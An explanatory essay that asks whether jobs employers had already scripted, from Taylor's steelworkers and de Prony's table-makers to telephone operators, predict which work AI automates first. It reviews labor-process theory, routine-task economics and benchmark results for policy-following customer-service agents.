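# Does prior scripting of human jobs predict which work AI automates first?

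## What a scripted job is and what the prediction claims

Many employers fix in advance what their workers say and do. Telephone agents ask their questions in a set order, fast-food cooks follow a timed sequence, and pilots check the aircraft against a list. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", began studying and dictating steelworkers' methods in the 1880s, long before artificial intelligence (AI) existed. Now that AI systems can hold a conversation and carry out office tasks, many people expect that the first jobs they take over will be those that employers had already reduced to a procedure. They reason that if a person can follow a procedure without using judgment, a machine can probably follow it too. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a scripted job and what counts as automating it.

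### Scripts, checklists, skill and knowledge

A job is scripted when someone else sets the worker's wording, steps or decision rules in advance. For example, *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman 1974), a Marxist history of how managers reorganized work, describes offices where correspondence clerks sorted incoming letters into standard inquiries and answered them with prewritten replies. The clerks chose neither the categories nor the words, and letters that needed individual treatment went to a higher-grade clerk. Instructions can also be spoken. At Bethlehem Steel, Taylor had a man with a watch tell a laborer called Schmidt when to lift a pig of iron, when to walk and when to rest.

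In checklisted work, the worker must confirm each step against a list, whether or not the work requires high skill. An airline pilot, for example, uses checklists but still needs long training for everything they leave out.

Deskilling means redesigning a job so that it needs less training, judgment or experience. Braverman's main example is the machinist. A machinist of Taylor's day started from a drawing and decided the speed, the depth of the cut, the shape of the tool and much else. Numerical control, which spread after the Second World War, put those decisions on a coded tape that controlled the machine. In a University of Michigan survey, companies said that training an operator cost about twelve times as much for conventional machines as for numerically controlled ones. Braverman himself converted this difference in cost into time, taking it to mean four months of training instead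 of four years.

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people have written down and can teach from documents. Programmers rely on it heavily, since manuals, textbooks and published code cover most of their trade. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that workers gain by practice but cannot fully explain, such as a baker's sense of when the dough is ready. It does not always protect a job from automation. In the bread factories that Braverman described, manufacturers introduced continuous mixing and metered dough, and replaced the baker with engineers and machine operatives. They did not have to write down the baker's skill, because the new process did not need it.

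These properties often occur together, but not always. The pilot follows a checklist but also needs a great deal of skill. The programmer uses codified knowledge, but nobody dictates the next line of code. Schmidt followed a very tight script, but a machine would have had to be able to lift iron to use it. The work people do also differs from the script they are given. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) cites a long line of empirical studies in which workers, managers and even executives did more than carry out the task as prescribed. A researcher who judges a job by its manual will therefore tend to overstate how scripted it is.

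### Language models and hand-written rules

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, and adjust those values until it predicts human writing well. They then train it further, on examples and feedback, to follow instructions. When it is connected to other software, it can also look up an order or issue a refund.

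In older business software, a programmer writes each rule by hand (if the purchase is less than thirty days old, allow the refund) and has to foresee every case. In Braverman's account of the computerized office of the early 1970s, staff had to translate everything into uniform codes beforehand because the computer could use only symbols in the expected form and position. A language model can take a rambling complaint as the customer wrote it. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) identifies this ordinary-language interface, together with unusually broad applicability and strong performance, as the break with earlier AI. Rule-based software also tends to stop at a case that nobody foresaw, whereas a language model will usually produce a plausible answer, right or wrong. The important difference for the prediction is that the older software could do nothing until somebody had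 written the rules, while a language model may not need them.

### From exposure to job loss

The statement that AI "will take" a job can mean several things. Consider a clerk at an insurance company who answers letters about changes of address. The job's exposure is the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up substantially, whether or not anyone uses one for them. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), for example, researchers selected tasks on which they expected a model to save a worker more than 10% of the time. Adoption begins when the insurer, or the clerk on her own initiative, actually uses the model. (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a measure called observed exposure: the share of an occupation's tasks that show real work-related use of its models, with automated use counted more heavily.)

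Augmentation means that AI helps a person who still performs the task, as when the model drafts a reply and the clerk corrects it and sends it. The insurer has automated the task if the model reads the letter, changes the record and replies with nobody involved. Displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does work that people did. Residual work is the tasks left to people after the easier ones are automated, perhaps the disputed claims and the letters that make no sense.

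None of these steps guarantees the next. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) classifies 78.7% of observed AI interactions as augmentation. Automating some of an occupation's tasks can also leave it with more workers than before. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two American occupations. Employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs was 249% higher in 2018 than in 1980, while employment of proofreaders was 60% lower. Relative to other workers' pay, however, proofreaders' pay rose after 2000 and taxi drivers' pay fell.

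In their explanation, the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the expert tasks, less trained people can enter the occupation, so employment grows and pay stagnates or falls. For example, a taxi driver with satellite navigation no longer needs to have learned the streets. If it removes the inexpert tasks, as a spelling checker does for a proofreader, the people who remain do more expert work for better pay, but there may be fewer of them. Most scripted tasks are probably inexpert, so automation could reduce employment in an only partly scripted job while making the job better for those who keep it.

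### The prediction in testable form

The prediction is that, other things being equal, the more fully employers had scripted a job before language models arrived, the earlier and more completely AI should take over its tasks. "Earlier" means that AI performs the tasks in normal business use sooner than it performs those of comparable unscripted jobs. Demonstrations and trials with a few hundred customers do not count. "More completely" means that AI does a larger share of the job's tasks without a person. This share is best weighted by working time, since a clerk may have twenty duties on paper and spend most of the day on two of them.

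It would count against "earlier" if AI came into normal use for unscripted work before scripted work, or at the same time. For example, companies might hand over programming before scripted telephone calls. One such pair would not refute the claim, because the two jobs differ in many other ways, but a pattern across many pairs would. It would count against "more completely" if AI handled the standard cases in scripted jobs but then stopped advancing, so that people kept as large a share of the work as they do in unscripted jobs. The prediction could easily be right about "earlier" and wrong about "more completely".

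The timing of the script also matters, because a company may write down its procedures in order to install AI. Anyone who measured scripting afterwards would find that automated jobs are well scripted, whatever led to their automation. Older software creates the opposite bias. It had already taken over some of the most rule-bound work, so the scripted jobs that people still held in 2022 were partly those that had been hard to automate. Neither part of the prediction covers job losses, which are a further step with their own causes.

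### Who expects what

The oldest argument for the prediction comes from labor-process writers, who study how employers turn the working time they have bought into actual work. They start from Braverman's deskilling thesis, which holds that managers collect what workers know, keep the planning for themselves, and give workers simplified tasks with instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. It gives management control over the pace and method of work and lets employers hire people at lower wages.

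It also prepares the work for machines. According to Braverman, employers divided office labor before they mechanized it. He retells a story from the French Revolution, when Prony had to produce a vast set of mathematical tables. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight competent calculators turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty people only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage, who designed some of the first calculating engines, foresaw that an engine would replace this last group. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* finds the same order, division of labor before machinery, in Babbage, Marx and Taylor.

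Braverman's critics mainly object that he treated workers as passive. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, review this debate and the complaint that he romanticized craft work. Andrew Friedman, for instance, argued that resistance pushed managers away from direct control and toward "responsible autonomy", in which workers get some leeway so long as they use it for the firm's ends. Woodcock, Briley and colleagues (2026), in *Braverman and Class Composition*, cite a passage in which Braverman described workers' lasting hostility to degraded work, but they grant that he never developed the point. Cohen, in *A Labour Process to Nowhere*, thinks the critics missed Braverman's real subject, which was the pursuit of profit, with control secondary. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, goes further than most critics and treats deskilling as a local, short-term exception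 to a long-run trend toward higher skill.

This dispute does little to weaken the prediction, because it is mostly about how much work managers scripted, or wanted to script. Even if they seldom scripted a whole job, the scripted parts could still be automated first. A remark by Braverman himself is a bigger problem. He wrote that clerks in the mechanized office largely lost the ability to cope with errors and special cases, and that the office worked badly whenever one came up. This is consistent with scripted work being automated earlier, but it gives a reason to doubt that such work will be automated more completely, because the exceptions remain.

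Many economists and management scholars make a similar forecast without any theory of control. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* summarizes research showing that earlier information technology automated routine tasks and complemented analytical and interpersonal ones. Shirangi and Pittinsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design*, extend this pattern to AI. In the first of their three phases, organizations apply AI to routine, easily codifiable tasks, such as scheduling and billing in a hospital. However, their framework is a set of propositions, and this part of it relies on research about ordinary computers. "Routine" is also not quite the same as "scripted", because economists' index of routine task intensity measures how much an occupation consists of repetitive, rule-following tasks, whether or not an employer wrote the rules.

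Others think that language models reverse the order, because these systems learn from text and expert occupations have produced a great deal of it. Jadhav and Danve tested four models on 263 text-based tasks covering 35 work skills. Mathematics (73.2) and programming (71.8) scored as the most automatable skills, and active listening (42.2) as the least. If that ranking carried over to whole jobs, programmers would be automated before telephone agents. The ranking deserves some caution, because the models are well behind those in use in late 2026 and because reading comprehension came second to last, an odd result for systems built on text. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, make a weaker claim. AI might raise the value of expertise that few people hold, or it might let more people into law, health care and software development. Either way, it would affect far more than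 routine work, but this does not imply that expert work would be automated first.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an inventory of arguments about AI risk, lists five in which routine work is automated first and high-skill work persists, and four in which machines also overtake people at programming, surgery and driving. Counts this small show only that both forecasts have supporters.

### Rival predictors

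Scripted jobs tend to share other features, and one of those may be what predicts automation. Researchers commonly link features of tasks to expert opinion about what AI can do, a method that Epoch AI's *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation* calls task feature analysis. Scripting is one candidate feature, but it has to be separated from at least five others: whether the work is text-based, whether it leaves records, whether its output is easy to check, what the labor costs, and who is liable for mistakes.

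The correspondence clerk's job was scripted, but it also consisted of reading and writing, which is what language models do. Comparing the clerk with Schmidt or a fast-food cook, whose scripted work is physical, helps to separate the two explanations. The effect of records is harder to separate from that of scripts, because an employer who scripts telephone calls will often record them too, and a model can learn from thousands of recorded calls without seeing the script. Braverman observed that clerical work was easy to reorganize partly because much of it was numerical, so managers could check it with totals at various points. Programmers can also check their code by running tests. If ease of checking determines which work AI automates first, it should automate clerical work and programming at about the same time, although only the clerks have a script.

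Labor cost may work against the prediction. Employers divide and script work partly to pay less for it. In the model of Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, a firm lowers its wage costs by giving each worker a narrower set of tasks, but this requires more coordination. Where wages are already low, each hour that AI saves is worth less, and only a large volume of work makes up for the difference. Liability can also work against the prediction. Some procedures exist because mistakes are dangerous and somebody has to answer for them. An airline, for example, may keep a person in charge of the cockpit even if AI could carry out every step on the checklist. In a plain comparison of scripted with unscripted jobs, text, records and easy checking could make scripting look more important than it is, while low wages and liability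 could hide a real effect.

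## Scripted work and earlier machines

For about two centuries, people have expected machines to take over work that had already been reduced to a procedure. The expectation began with a set of mathematical tables, and economists later built a theory of computerization on much the same idea. The idea fits the history of office computers fairly well, but it fits that of the telephone exchange less well, at least in timing.

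### De Prony's tables and Babbage's engine

In the 1790s the French revolutionary government wanted new logarithmic and trigonometric tables to go with its decimal measures. The engineer Gaspard de Prony had read Adam Smith on the division of labor in pin-making, and he decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. His project, which Braverman retold, divided the workers into three groups, and the lowest group only added and subtracted.

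Addition was enough because de Prony used the method of differences. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2. Someone who doesn't know how to square a number can therefore extend the table by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25. Logarithms don't have constant differences, but over a short stretch a polynomial approximates them closely enough for the same method to work. The middle group calculated the starting values and differences for each stretch, and the bottom group filled in the rest of the sheet. The middle group could then check the results without repeating all the sums.

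Charles Babbage described the project in his 1832 book on machinery and manufactures. He reported that nine-tenths of the bottom group knew no arithmetic beyond the two operations they performed, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. If the work needed no understanding, gear wheels could do it. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do these same additions.

Babbage never finished the engine, however. A Swedish father and son, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, had a full-sized one working in the 1850s, but in 1938 the American government still opened a project in New York that employed hundreds of people to compute tables by hand. The project divided the arithmetic much as de Prony had. It is hard to think of a more completely scripted job, yet people went on doing it for well over a century. Cheap labor was probably part of the reason, since, as Babbage pointed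 out, an employer who divides the work has to pay for skill only where the work needs it.

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher of technology, draws a general theory from this episode in *The Eye of the Master* (2023). He argues that inventors copy a division of labor that workers and managers have already worked out, so they mechanize the organization of many people's work rather than one person's thinking. He applies this to the Difference Engine and to modern AI, whose developers draw on the recorded knowledge and behavior of very large numbers of people. If he is right, scripted work should be automated first because the script already provides much of the design. The theory fits calculation very well but is doubtful as a general rule, because manufacturers can also make the same product in a different way, as bread factories did when they replaced the baker's method of making dough with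 a continuous process.

### Rules that a programmer can state

Economists reached a similar forecast by asking which tasks conventional software could do. Such software follows hand-written rules, so in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task "routine" if a programmer can understand it well enough to state those rules in full. Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive assembly and a bank teller's repetitive customer service are routine by this definition. Medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing people are not. At the time, the three economists also considered truck driving non-routine.

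Their model is short. Output depends on routine labor R, computer capital C and nonroutine labor N:

Output = (R + C)^(1−b) × N^b, with b between 0 and 1

Routine labor (R) and computing (C) are added together, so a unit of computing replaces a unit of routine labor. As computers become cheaper, the pay for a unit of routine work has to fall with them. Nonroutine labor (N) multiplies that sum, so more computing makes nonroutine workers more productive. Firms and industries that use a lot of routine labor have the most to gain from computers, so they should invest in them soonest.

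American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this. Where computers spread faster, workers spent less of their effort on routine tasks and more on nonroutine thinking and communication. The model could account for an estimated 60% of the shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, write that the resulting grid of tasks (routine or nonroutine, cognitive or manual) organized a generation of labor economics, but that exposure scores for language models have since upended its ranking.

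This is good evidence about routine work, but routine work is not quite the same as scripted work. Preparing a simple tax return follows rules that can be programmed, even if no manager wrote them down for the accountant. A hotel may instruct its receptionists to greet guests warmly and calm the angry ones, but no programmer in 2003 could have turned those instructions into a working program. The model also makes no distinction among routine tasks, so it doesn't predict which of them will be automated first.

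### Routine task intensity and its record

Autor and David Dorn turned the argument into a single number for each occupation in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs...* (2013). This is the index of routine task intensity, or RTI:

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the three scores come from government job analysts' ratings for the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing, so the index is the logarithm of the ratio of the routine score to the product of the other two. The following scores are invented to show the arithmetic.

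| Job | Routine | Manual | Abstract | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | 8 | 2 | 2 | ln(8/4) = 0.69 |
| Telephone agent | 4 | 1 | 2 | ln(4/2) = 0.69 |
| Department manager | 4 | 1 | 8 | ln(4/8) = −0.69 |
| Delivery driver | 2 | 8 | 2 | ln(2/16) = −2.08 |

The telephone agent's job has half the routine content of the payroll clerk's but scores just as high because it involves so little physical coordination. A high score can therefore mean that a job is full of rules, or that it is done at a desk and requires little analysis.

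The index predicted employment well for its period. Autor and Dorn compared U.S. local labor markets between 1980 and 2005. Areas that started with more workers in high-RTI occupations, such as secretaries and bookkeepers, adopted computers faster. Their less educated workers moved from routine jobs into service jobs, and pay grew faster at the top and bottom than in the middle. Nationally, the share of working hours that people without a college education spent in service occupations rose by about half.

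Those service occupations include food preparation, so fast-food cooks, despite their scripted work, belong to the group that grew while routine office work shrank. In this period at least, whether a job was done at a desk seems to have affected its decline as much as whether it was scripted.

Critics cited by Jeong and Lee (2024), in *Measuring Routine and Cognitive Task Indices Using Large Language Models*, also object that the ratings behind the index omit repetitiveness, which most people would consider the core of routine work, and count finger dexterity instead. Jeong and Lee responded by having two language models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Opus 3, score almost 24,000 task descriptions from 0 (not routine) to 1 (routine). Resolving customer complaints, for instance, received 0.3 from one model and 0.4 from the other. But they instructed the models to reserve the top score for tasks that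 current technology could perform without human oversight, so using the scores to forecast automation would be partly circular. The 2003 definition of "routine" has a milder form of this problem because it refers to what a programmed machine can do. A measure of scripting avoids the problem as long as it records only what the employer dictated.

### Polanyi's paradox

If a program needs stated rules, computerization should stop where people cannot state them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", referring to tacit knowledge, such as the ability to recognize a friend's face or to hear that a caller is losing patience. Autor later called the obstacle this creates for programmers "Polanyi's paradox". Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast of computerization also relied on a list of abilities that engineers had trouble reproducing.

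People usually apply the paradox to skilled or physical work, but it also applies within scripted jobs. A script's author writes for a human reader and leaves out whatever any human can do. A person can easily follow the instruction "If the customer objects to the price, read paragraph four", but a conventional program could not, because it would first have to tell an objection from a question, over a bad line and in whatever words the customer used. So even a fully scripted job could be too hard for older software.

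Autor described two ways around the obstacle. Engineers can change the work environment so that the task no longer requires tacit knowledge, or they can build a machine that infers the rules from examples. Language models are an example of the second. For most of the twentieth century, only the first was available on any scale. Telephone companies used it to automate one of the most tightly scripted jobs of the time.

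### Telephone operators

Before dial telephones, callers told an operator which number they wanted, and the operator connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The operator's words were largely fixed. A newspaper report from 1909, Papers Past's *Telephone Politeness*, lists the "standard expressions" that the British Post Office made compulsory for its long-distance operators. They included "Trunks, number, please", "Leeds wants you now" and a set question for callers whose three minutes had run out. The Post Office also recommended a rising inflection. *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators* (2007), a review of four histories of the occupation, describes similar scripting in the United States. Early operators there had time to chat with subscribers, until managers introduced scientific management and required them to keep to phrases memorized from a manual.

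The physical work was just as regimented. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that in a large exchange, an "A" operator answered the caller and passed the call to a "B" operator, who completed the connection. At busy times, an "A" operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000.

Mechanical switching removed the conversation between caller and operator. No machine of the period could understand a spoken number, which was the tacit part of the operator's job, so engineers had subscribers dial the number instead. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses down the line, which moved a series of selectors at the exchange until a circuit joined the two telephones. According to a guide for telephone users on Project Gutenberg, the dial tone serves the same purpose as the operator's "Number, please!"

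This fits poorly with the view that machines copy an existing division of labor. The selectors took over the "B" operator's task of completing the circuit, but much of the "A" operator's work went to the customer. The invention also came before the script. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented his automatic switch in 1889, twenty years before the British list of standard expressions.

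In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that the number of young women working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80% after American cities switched to dial service. They collected the dates of the switches, mostly from local newspapers, and matched them to census records from 1910 to 1940. They concentrated on cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually switched at once, and compared 261 such cities with more than 2,500 that had not yet switched.

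Feigenbaum and Gross followed women who already worked as operators from one census to the next, using family trees on a genealogy website because most women changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone operators than those elsewhere, a drop of roughly a third. Women who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. The switch also made women who were still working about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

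Younger women who entered the labor market afterwards did better. Their overall employment rate did not fall, because secretarial and restaurant work grew. This result is tentative, because the switch removed operator jobs equal to about 0.7% of all young women in these cities, and the data can rule out an equally large fall in total employment only at roughly the 10% significance level.

Nationally, though, the occupation was larger after two decades of automation than before, because demand for calls grew so fast. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, by which time 60% of the telephones in the Bell System, AT&T's network of local companies, had dials. Hotels, hospitals and other businesses employed another 41,000 switchboard operators, up from 6,000 in 1920.

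### Why AT&T needed almost ninety years

Strowger's switch dates from 1889, but AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It closed its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. Britain and Australia were about as slow, so the delay is unlikely to be due to something peculiar to AT&T.

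Part of the delay was technical. AT&T's early trials neither saved money nor improved the service, and its engineers did not recommend the equipment for large cities until 1917. But Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay to how the rest of the business depended on the operator. She timed calls, wrote the billing tickets, helped people who did not know the number and reported faults. Automatic switching needed new telephones, new directories, new billing arrangements and a public willing to dial. Callers in big cities had always asked for an exchange by name, which they could not dial until telephones had letters beside the ten numerals.

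Their model illustrates this with simple arithmetic. Suppose one activity, such as billing, costs 1 per call before any savings. Automating the switching saves 0.10, automating the billing saves another 0.10, and using the same kind of technology for both, whether manual or automatic, saves 0.15 because the two fit together. With everything manual, the cost is 0.85. If the company automates only the switching, it gains 0.10 but loses the 0.15, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both, the cost drops to 0.65, but the company must also pay to change the whole system. A company in this position may sensibly leave a simple, fully scripted task to people for years.

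After 1919, how soon a city's telephone switching was automated depended mostly on the size of its market. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Manual switching became unmanageable in big cities but stayed adequate in small towns. By 1940, some or all of the service was automatic in 98% of the fifty largest cities, but in only 7% of those outside the top five hundred.

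Historians disagree about the company's motives. According to the review of the four books, Stephen Norwood holds that the Bell companies brought in the dial to break the operators' union and hold down labor costs, which is what labor-process writers would expect. Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities with unionized operators were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940. But population explains nearly ten times as much of the variation as any other factor they tested, and AT&T's engineers made their recommendation before the big postwar strikes. Unions may have affected the choice of some cities, but the growth of the network seems to explain the program as a whole better.

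The case of telephone operators gives mixed evidence for the claim that scripted work is automated "earlier". Within the operator's job, automation roughly followed the predicted order. Machines took over local connections, the most standardized part, while people kept handling long-distance calls, information and emergencies. Operators also lost their jobs while secretarial work, which nobody could script as tightly, was still expanding.

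However, scripting explains almost nothing about why some places automated before others. Lawrence and Lowell are similar mill towns in Massachusetts, ten miles apart. Lawrence switched to dial in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939, though operators in Lowell probably did not have much more freedom in what they said. In a case like this, scripting can at most identify which tasks a machine might take. The date depended on the number of subscribers, how well the equipment fitted the rest of the business, and when a regional manager decided to go ahead.

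### The scripted jobs that were left

Each round of automation also changes the jobs left for the next. After the switch to dial, the calls that still needed an operator were the more complicated ones, and the companies wanted experienced women to handle them. The share of telephone-company operators who were between 16 and 25 years old fell from more than two-thirds in 1920 to little more than a quarter in 1940. Anyone who chose operators in 1940 as a typical scripted job, to see how soon machines would replace them, would have been studying the more complicated work that dial had left behind.

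Any test of the prediction has the same problem if it starts in 2022. By then cash machines, online booking and phone menus had taken over many exchanges in which both sides could follow a fixed form, and something had prevented software from taking over each of the scripted jobs that remained.

How this distorts a comparison depends on what kept the remaining scripted jobs from being automated earlier. In many cases it was probably language. A bank's telephone agent may read every sentence from a screen and still have to work out what the caller wants. Language models remove this obstacle, so such jobs could be automated quickly, and a researcher might then attribute the change to scripting when it came from the machine's new ability to understand speech. In other cases the obstacle was a small volume of work, complicated old computer systems, legal responsibility, or customers who insisted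 on a person. Language models do little about these obstacles, so the jobs would look resistant after 2022, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that scripting makes no difference.

Selection can therefore bias the result in either direction, and controlling for pay or education does not correct the bias. It would help to know why older software had not automated each scripted job. An agent who explains insurance renewals to confused callers and a clerk in a rural office may follow equally strict scripts, but the agent's job remained because software could not follow a conversation, while the clerk's remained because forty transactions a day were too few to justify automation.

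## Written procedures as instructions for language models

A company can paste its refund manual into a language model's instructions instead of having a programmer turn each rule into code. If that works well, companies that already have manuals should be able to automate sooner than companies that don't. How much sooner depends on how much a model needs the manual and how hard it would be for the other companies to write one.

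### From manual to agent

An agent is a language model that can take actions in other software. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simple one for an imaginary online shop to test how well it served customers. A real company would go through much the same steps:

1. The company puts its policy into the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Under the shop's policy, for example, customers can exchange an order only after delivery.
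2. It gives the model a list of tools, which are actions in the company's own software. The shop has fifteen. Seven of them change the records (cancel an order, start a return), and the others look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a person.
3. A customer writes in. The model either replies or produces a line of text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as the order number. Ordinary software runs the tool and sends back the result.
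4. The model compares the result with the policy.
5. If the policy allows the request and the customer confirms it, the model calls the tool that makes the change. Otherwise it refuses, offers an alternative or passes the case to a person.

The company can also build a rule into the tools. The shop's software rejects an exchange if the order has not arrived, whatever the model decides. For a fictional airline in the same test, the model has to work out from the written policy how many bags to charge for. Rules in the software are safer, but a programmer still has to write each one. *SOPRAG* (2026) lists several research systems that fall between these two approaches, for instance by converting a written procedure into a workflow for the agent.

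### One refund request

One of the shop's simulated customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows either one return or one exchange per delivered order. Davis wants whichever saves her more money and wants to hear both amounts. The agent has to look up the order, find the cheapest beds and chairs, work out that the return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts, and refund the bottle.

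Yao and colleagues designed their tasks so that each request has exactly one correct outcome, but company manuals are rarely that clear. Suppose the shop's manual also requires staff to check that a returned item is unused, but doesn't explain how. An experienced employee would ask for a photograph, while a model may take the customer's word. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in a real clinic's procedure for registering patients. Two steps require staff to verify the patient's insurance, with no explanation of how to do it or why to do it twice.

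Rules can also conflict. A customer who bought something with a voucher might be due a refund to their card under the returns page but only store credit under the promotions page. An employee would ask a supervisor. A model can also pass the case on, but only if it notices the conflict. Other rules have exceptions that nobody wrote down. The manual might allow returns for thirty days after purchase, but if a parcel arrived three weeks late, the staff may always have counted from the day of delivery.

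Agents are more likely to fail on long procedures, even when every rule is clear. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a twenty-step procedure correctly only about 82% of the time (0.99 to the 20th power), assuming its mistakes are independent. In one τ-bench conversation, a customer wanted to correct the address on all of their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one order.

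### Tests of agents with a rulebook

In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's records with the one correct outcome and checks whether the customer got the necessary information. There are 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline. The best model in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. In about a quarter of its failures at the shop, it had misunderstood or overlooked a rule, and in 55% it had filled in the wrong details for an action or given the customer wrong or incomplete information.

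GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so these scores mostly show where the technology started. Later tests are more demanding. The successor τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, adds technical support for a telecom company. The customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through part of the procedure. *T1-Bench* (2026) extends the format to requests that involve several kinds of service, each with its own policies.

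SOP-Bench is closer to industrial paperwork. A standard operating procedure, or SOP, gives an organization's official written instructions for a recurring task. Nandi and colleagues at Amazon had a language model draft SOPs for ten industries and had people check them. The 1,811 tasks include classifying dangerous goods, inspecting aircraft and registering patients. The researchers then deliberately added background, outdated alternatives and unnecessary tools to some of the documents, because real manuals contain this sort of clutter.

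In June 2025, one common type of agent completed an average of 27% of the tasks and another completed 48%. When the agents had far more tools than a task needed, they called a wrong one almost every time. Success also varied considerably across industries, so Nandi and colleagues recommend testing agents on each kind of work before deploying them.

When the model drafted procedures, it wrote vague steps unless the researchers first specified the data. For example, it wrote that a patient's smoking risk should be calculated by the "preferred methodology". With the data specified, the same step listed the permitted answers (never, former, current). An employee can manage with the vague version because a colleague will explain it. Companies wrote their existing manuals for such employees, so many probably need editing before an agent can use them.

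### What the procedure adds

A high score with a procedure doesn't prove that the procedure helped, so Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the policy deleted from its instructions. Its success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% at the shop, but from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so the model could mostly guess them, but it could not guess how many free bags the airline allows each class of member. The older GPT-3.5 lost only about one percentage point at the airline, because it could barely apply the rules even when it had them.

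*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on a wider range of work. It tested "skills", which are folders an agent can open when needed, containing written instructions for a type of task and sometimes small programs or reference material. The study ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills written by people. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

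Skills raised success rates most on tasks that needed specialized methods. When asked to identify river stations at risk of flooding, agents without a skill improvised their statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the U.S. Geological Survey's standard method, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. The gain was smaller in office work, from 40.5% to 53.0%. In software engineering it was only 11.6 points, probably because models had already learned much of the procedure in training.

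Short and medium-length skills added about 20 points, while the most exhaustive ones added less than 1, though only five tasks had skills that long. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skill made the results worse, typically because it prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. A long company manual may therefore be less useful to an agent than two pages on what an outsider would get wrong.

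These gains are probably larger than a company should expect. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the best quarter of those available. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) adds that in nearly all such tests someone has already picked the right skill for the task, whereas an agent at work has to find it in the company's installed library.

Better models can make up for some missing instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, solved 51.5% of the tasks without skills, slightly more than the average agent solved with them. Skills still raised its score by 16 percentage points.

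### Being right every time

A software developer can let an agent attempt a task several times and keep the version that passes the tests. A shop can't do this with refunds, because every attempt may pay out money. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter score, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number that succeeded, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. If five out of six attempts succeed, the ordinary score is 83%. But of the 15 possible sets of four attempts, only 5 contain no failure, so pass^4 is 33%. GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell from about 61% for one attempt to less than 25% when all eight attempts had to succeed.

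*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of score to the models of late 2026. Its tasks are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following an instruction about format, and come in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model has to get all four variants right on four attempts each, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but passed only 85.8% of the groups on average.

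| Model | Single answers right | All sixteen right | All sixteen, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the first one raised to the 16th power. The models did much better than those figures because their errors cluster. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. A company can find such cases in testing and send them to a person, but it can't do this with the other half, where the same request sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

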